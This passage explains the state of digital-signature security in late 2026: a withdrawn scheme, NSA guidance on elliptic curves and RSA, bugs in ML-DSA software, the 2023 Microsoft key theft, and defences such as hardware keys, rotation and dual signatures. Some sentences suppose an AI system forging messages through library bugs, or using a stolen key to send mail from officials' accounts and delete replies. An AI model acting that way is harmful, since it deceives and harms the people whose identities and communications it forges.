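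Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery. He told people to assume that it concerned "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to Tsai. Prince knew more than the others but may just have been cautious, and there is not enough public evidence to determine whether RSA is affected.

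| Scheme | Examples of use | Public evidence on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | None | Weakened and withdrawn |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Signal's identity keys, signed phone calls | Probably weakened, according to Valsorda; Hurst is unsure |
| RSA | Signed routing records, most signed email | Allowed by the NSA as a stopgap; Prince advises caution |
| ML-DSA | Just beginning | No practical attack known |

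If Valsorda is right, someone with the new method could calculate a phone company's secret key from its public key and sign false calls at level A, without deceiving anyone at the company. He suspects the attack is expensive for now, because US officials denied only an "immediate and widespread" threat. An expensive attack makes the most sense against a key that many people rely on, such as a certificate authority's.

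Breaking a scheme in the future does less harm to today's signatures than to today's encryption. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted email now and read it once the encryption is broken, but a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. Old documents are an exception, because once a signature scheme is broken, anyone can forge a letter and date it 2026. A genuine letter from that year would then need a time stamp made with a scheme that is still secure to distinguish it from a forgery.

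### Faults in the software that signs and checks

A secure scheme can still fail because of a programming mistake. Bernstein's *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* cites a review of 312 vulnerabilities that developers of eight widely used cryptographic libraries announced between 2010 and 2020. About 27% were in the cryptography itself, and the rest included ordinary faults such as mishandled memory. In three of the libraries, a vulnerability stayed exploitable for five years on average.

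New schemes need new code, which brings new mistakes. People have announced at least four vulnerabilities in software for ML-DSA and its earlier versions. Two of them were in a library that its makers had advertised as formally verified, meaning they had checked its correctness mathematically. Neither of those two let anyone forge new messages.

To find out how bad such a mistake could be, Bernstein made a small change to ML-DSA software, modelled on a real error from 2017. The altered program passed typical tests, and its signatures verified normally. An ordinary laptop then took one second to calculate a key that could sign anything, using the public key and two signatures. The experiment shows that a signer could leak the key for years without seeing an error message, but Bernstein planted the fault himself, so it does not show that any library in use has one.

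AI models are already good at finding such faults. Before the HAWK result, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. In early June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that AI "isn't advancing cryptography" but had a superhuman ability to find flaws in software. The HAWK announcement eight weeks later made the first claim out of date, but the second still seems right. For an AI system trying to forge a message, exploiting a bug in a library is probably easier than breaking the mathematics, as the flaw in APT's signature checks suggested in November.

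Developers can run the same models on their own code before they release it. Saarinen thinks this will improve security in the long run, since "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". The danger is greatest in software that nobody updates.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

Wang and colleagues' other condition is that keys stay secret. In 2023, intruders whom the US government linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its review of the case in 2024.

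When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, the company issues a token, which works like a signed admission ticket:

s = Sign(sk, user, service, expiry time)

The mail server runs Verify on the token and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. With Microsoft's secret key, the intruders could forge a token for any user. Microsoft meant the key only for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com, but a fault in its software made the mail servers accept it for organisations as well. The signatures were mathematically valid, so the servers could not tell the intruders' tokens from Microsoft's own.

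The board found that the intruders had accessed the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. No signature check had failed, and the department discovered the theft because it had set up an alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them at all. The board called the intrusion preventable, though Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key when the board finished its review.

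These intruders seem to have wanted to read mail. Even without unusual mathematical ability, an AI system with the same key might also have sent messages from hundreds of officials' real accounts, or deleted replies before the officials saw them.

### Protecting keys and combining schemes

An organisation can keep its signing key in dedicated hardware that makes signatures but never releases the key. After the theft, Microsoft moved its token-signing keys into such hardware and automated their replacement. The design by Wang and colleagues also keeps signing terminals offline and switched off between uses, and stores the keys in separate USB devices. Offline signing suits a set of rules that changes once a month better than a mail server that signs thousands of messages an hour.

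Storing the key in hardware stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder who controls the attached computer can still make the hardware sign false messages, as Horshack did with his camera. The intruder loses this ability when the owner regains control of the computer, but a stolen key works until everyone rejects it.

Regular replacement, or rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule and the servers had stopped accepting it, the key would have been useless two years before the intrusion. Revocation does the same in an emergency, but as the Nikon case showed, it works only if the verification software checks whether a key has been revoked.

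To guard against a mathematical surprise, a sender can sign each message twice, with schemes that depend on unrelated problems. The reader's software accepts the message only if

Verify1(pk1, m, s1) = true and Verify2(pk2, m, s2) = true

Suppose that each scheme has a 5% chance of failing in the next few years and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The true figure is probably higher, because one advance in AI could weaken both schemes and one break-in could expose both keys. Software must also require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, it would be only as strong as the weaker scheme.

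Bernstein recommends pairing ML-DSA with Ed25519, a popular scheme that uses a 256-bit curve. He estimates that attackers would break far fewer of these paired keys than of ML-DSA keys alone, even for years after the first quantum attack. Opponents say the extra work delays the move to quantum-resistant signatures. His estimate predates the December warnings, and Valsorda now distrusts Ed25519, among other schemes. The pairing still seems worthwhile if the new attack on the curve is expensive, because a bug in ML-DSA software could let anyone with a laptop forge signatures, and the second signature would stop most of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also encourages combinations, and wants NIST to standardise schemes with more varied foundations even if they are less efficient.

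### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, but signatures have been replaced more slowly than encryption. Valsorda writes that quantum-resistant key exchange is already widely available for web connections, while ML-DSA signatures are far less available for certificates. He had considered signatures less urgent because quantum computers able to forge them did not yet exist. Since the NSA's warning, he wants both replaced now.

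*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January 2027 under the NSA's rules for national security systems. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch in several years, now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Where ML-DSA is not yet possible, the NSA accepts P-384 or RSA keys of about 3,000 bits for root certificates, and 2,000 bits for some older systems.

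Hurst thinks organisations should also be able to change algorithms again without an outage, whichever reading of the NSA's advice is correct. HAWK shows why, since it went from a promising candidate to a withdrawn one in under three months. A software maker can prepare by recording which algorithm each key uses and testing a replacement before it needs one. Devices that cannot receive updates have to keep using the scheme they shipped with.

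Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once the checking software no longer trusts any vulnerable key, so adding a stronger scheme is not enough while the weaker one is still accepted. Even if a ministry signed every email with ML-DSA, a forger who had broken one old certificate authority's key could still issue a false certificate in the minister's name. A recipient's phone would accept that certificate for as long as the authority stayed on the phone's trust list.
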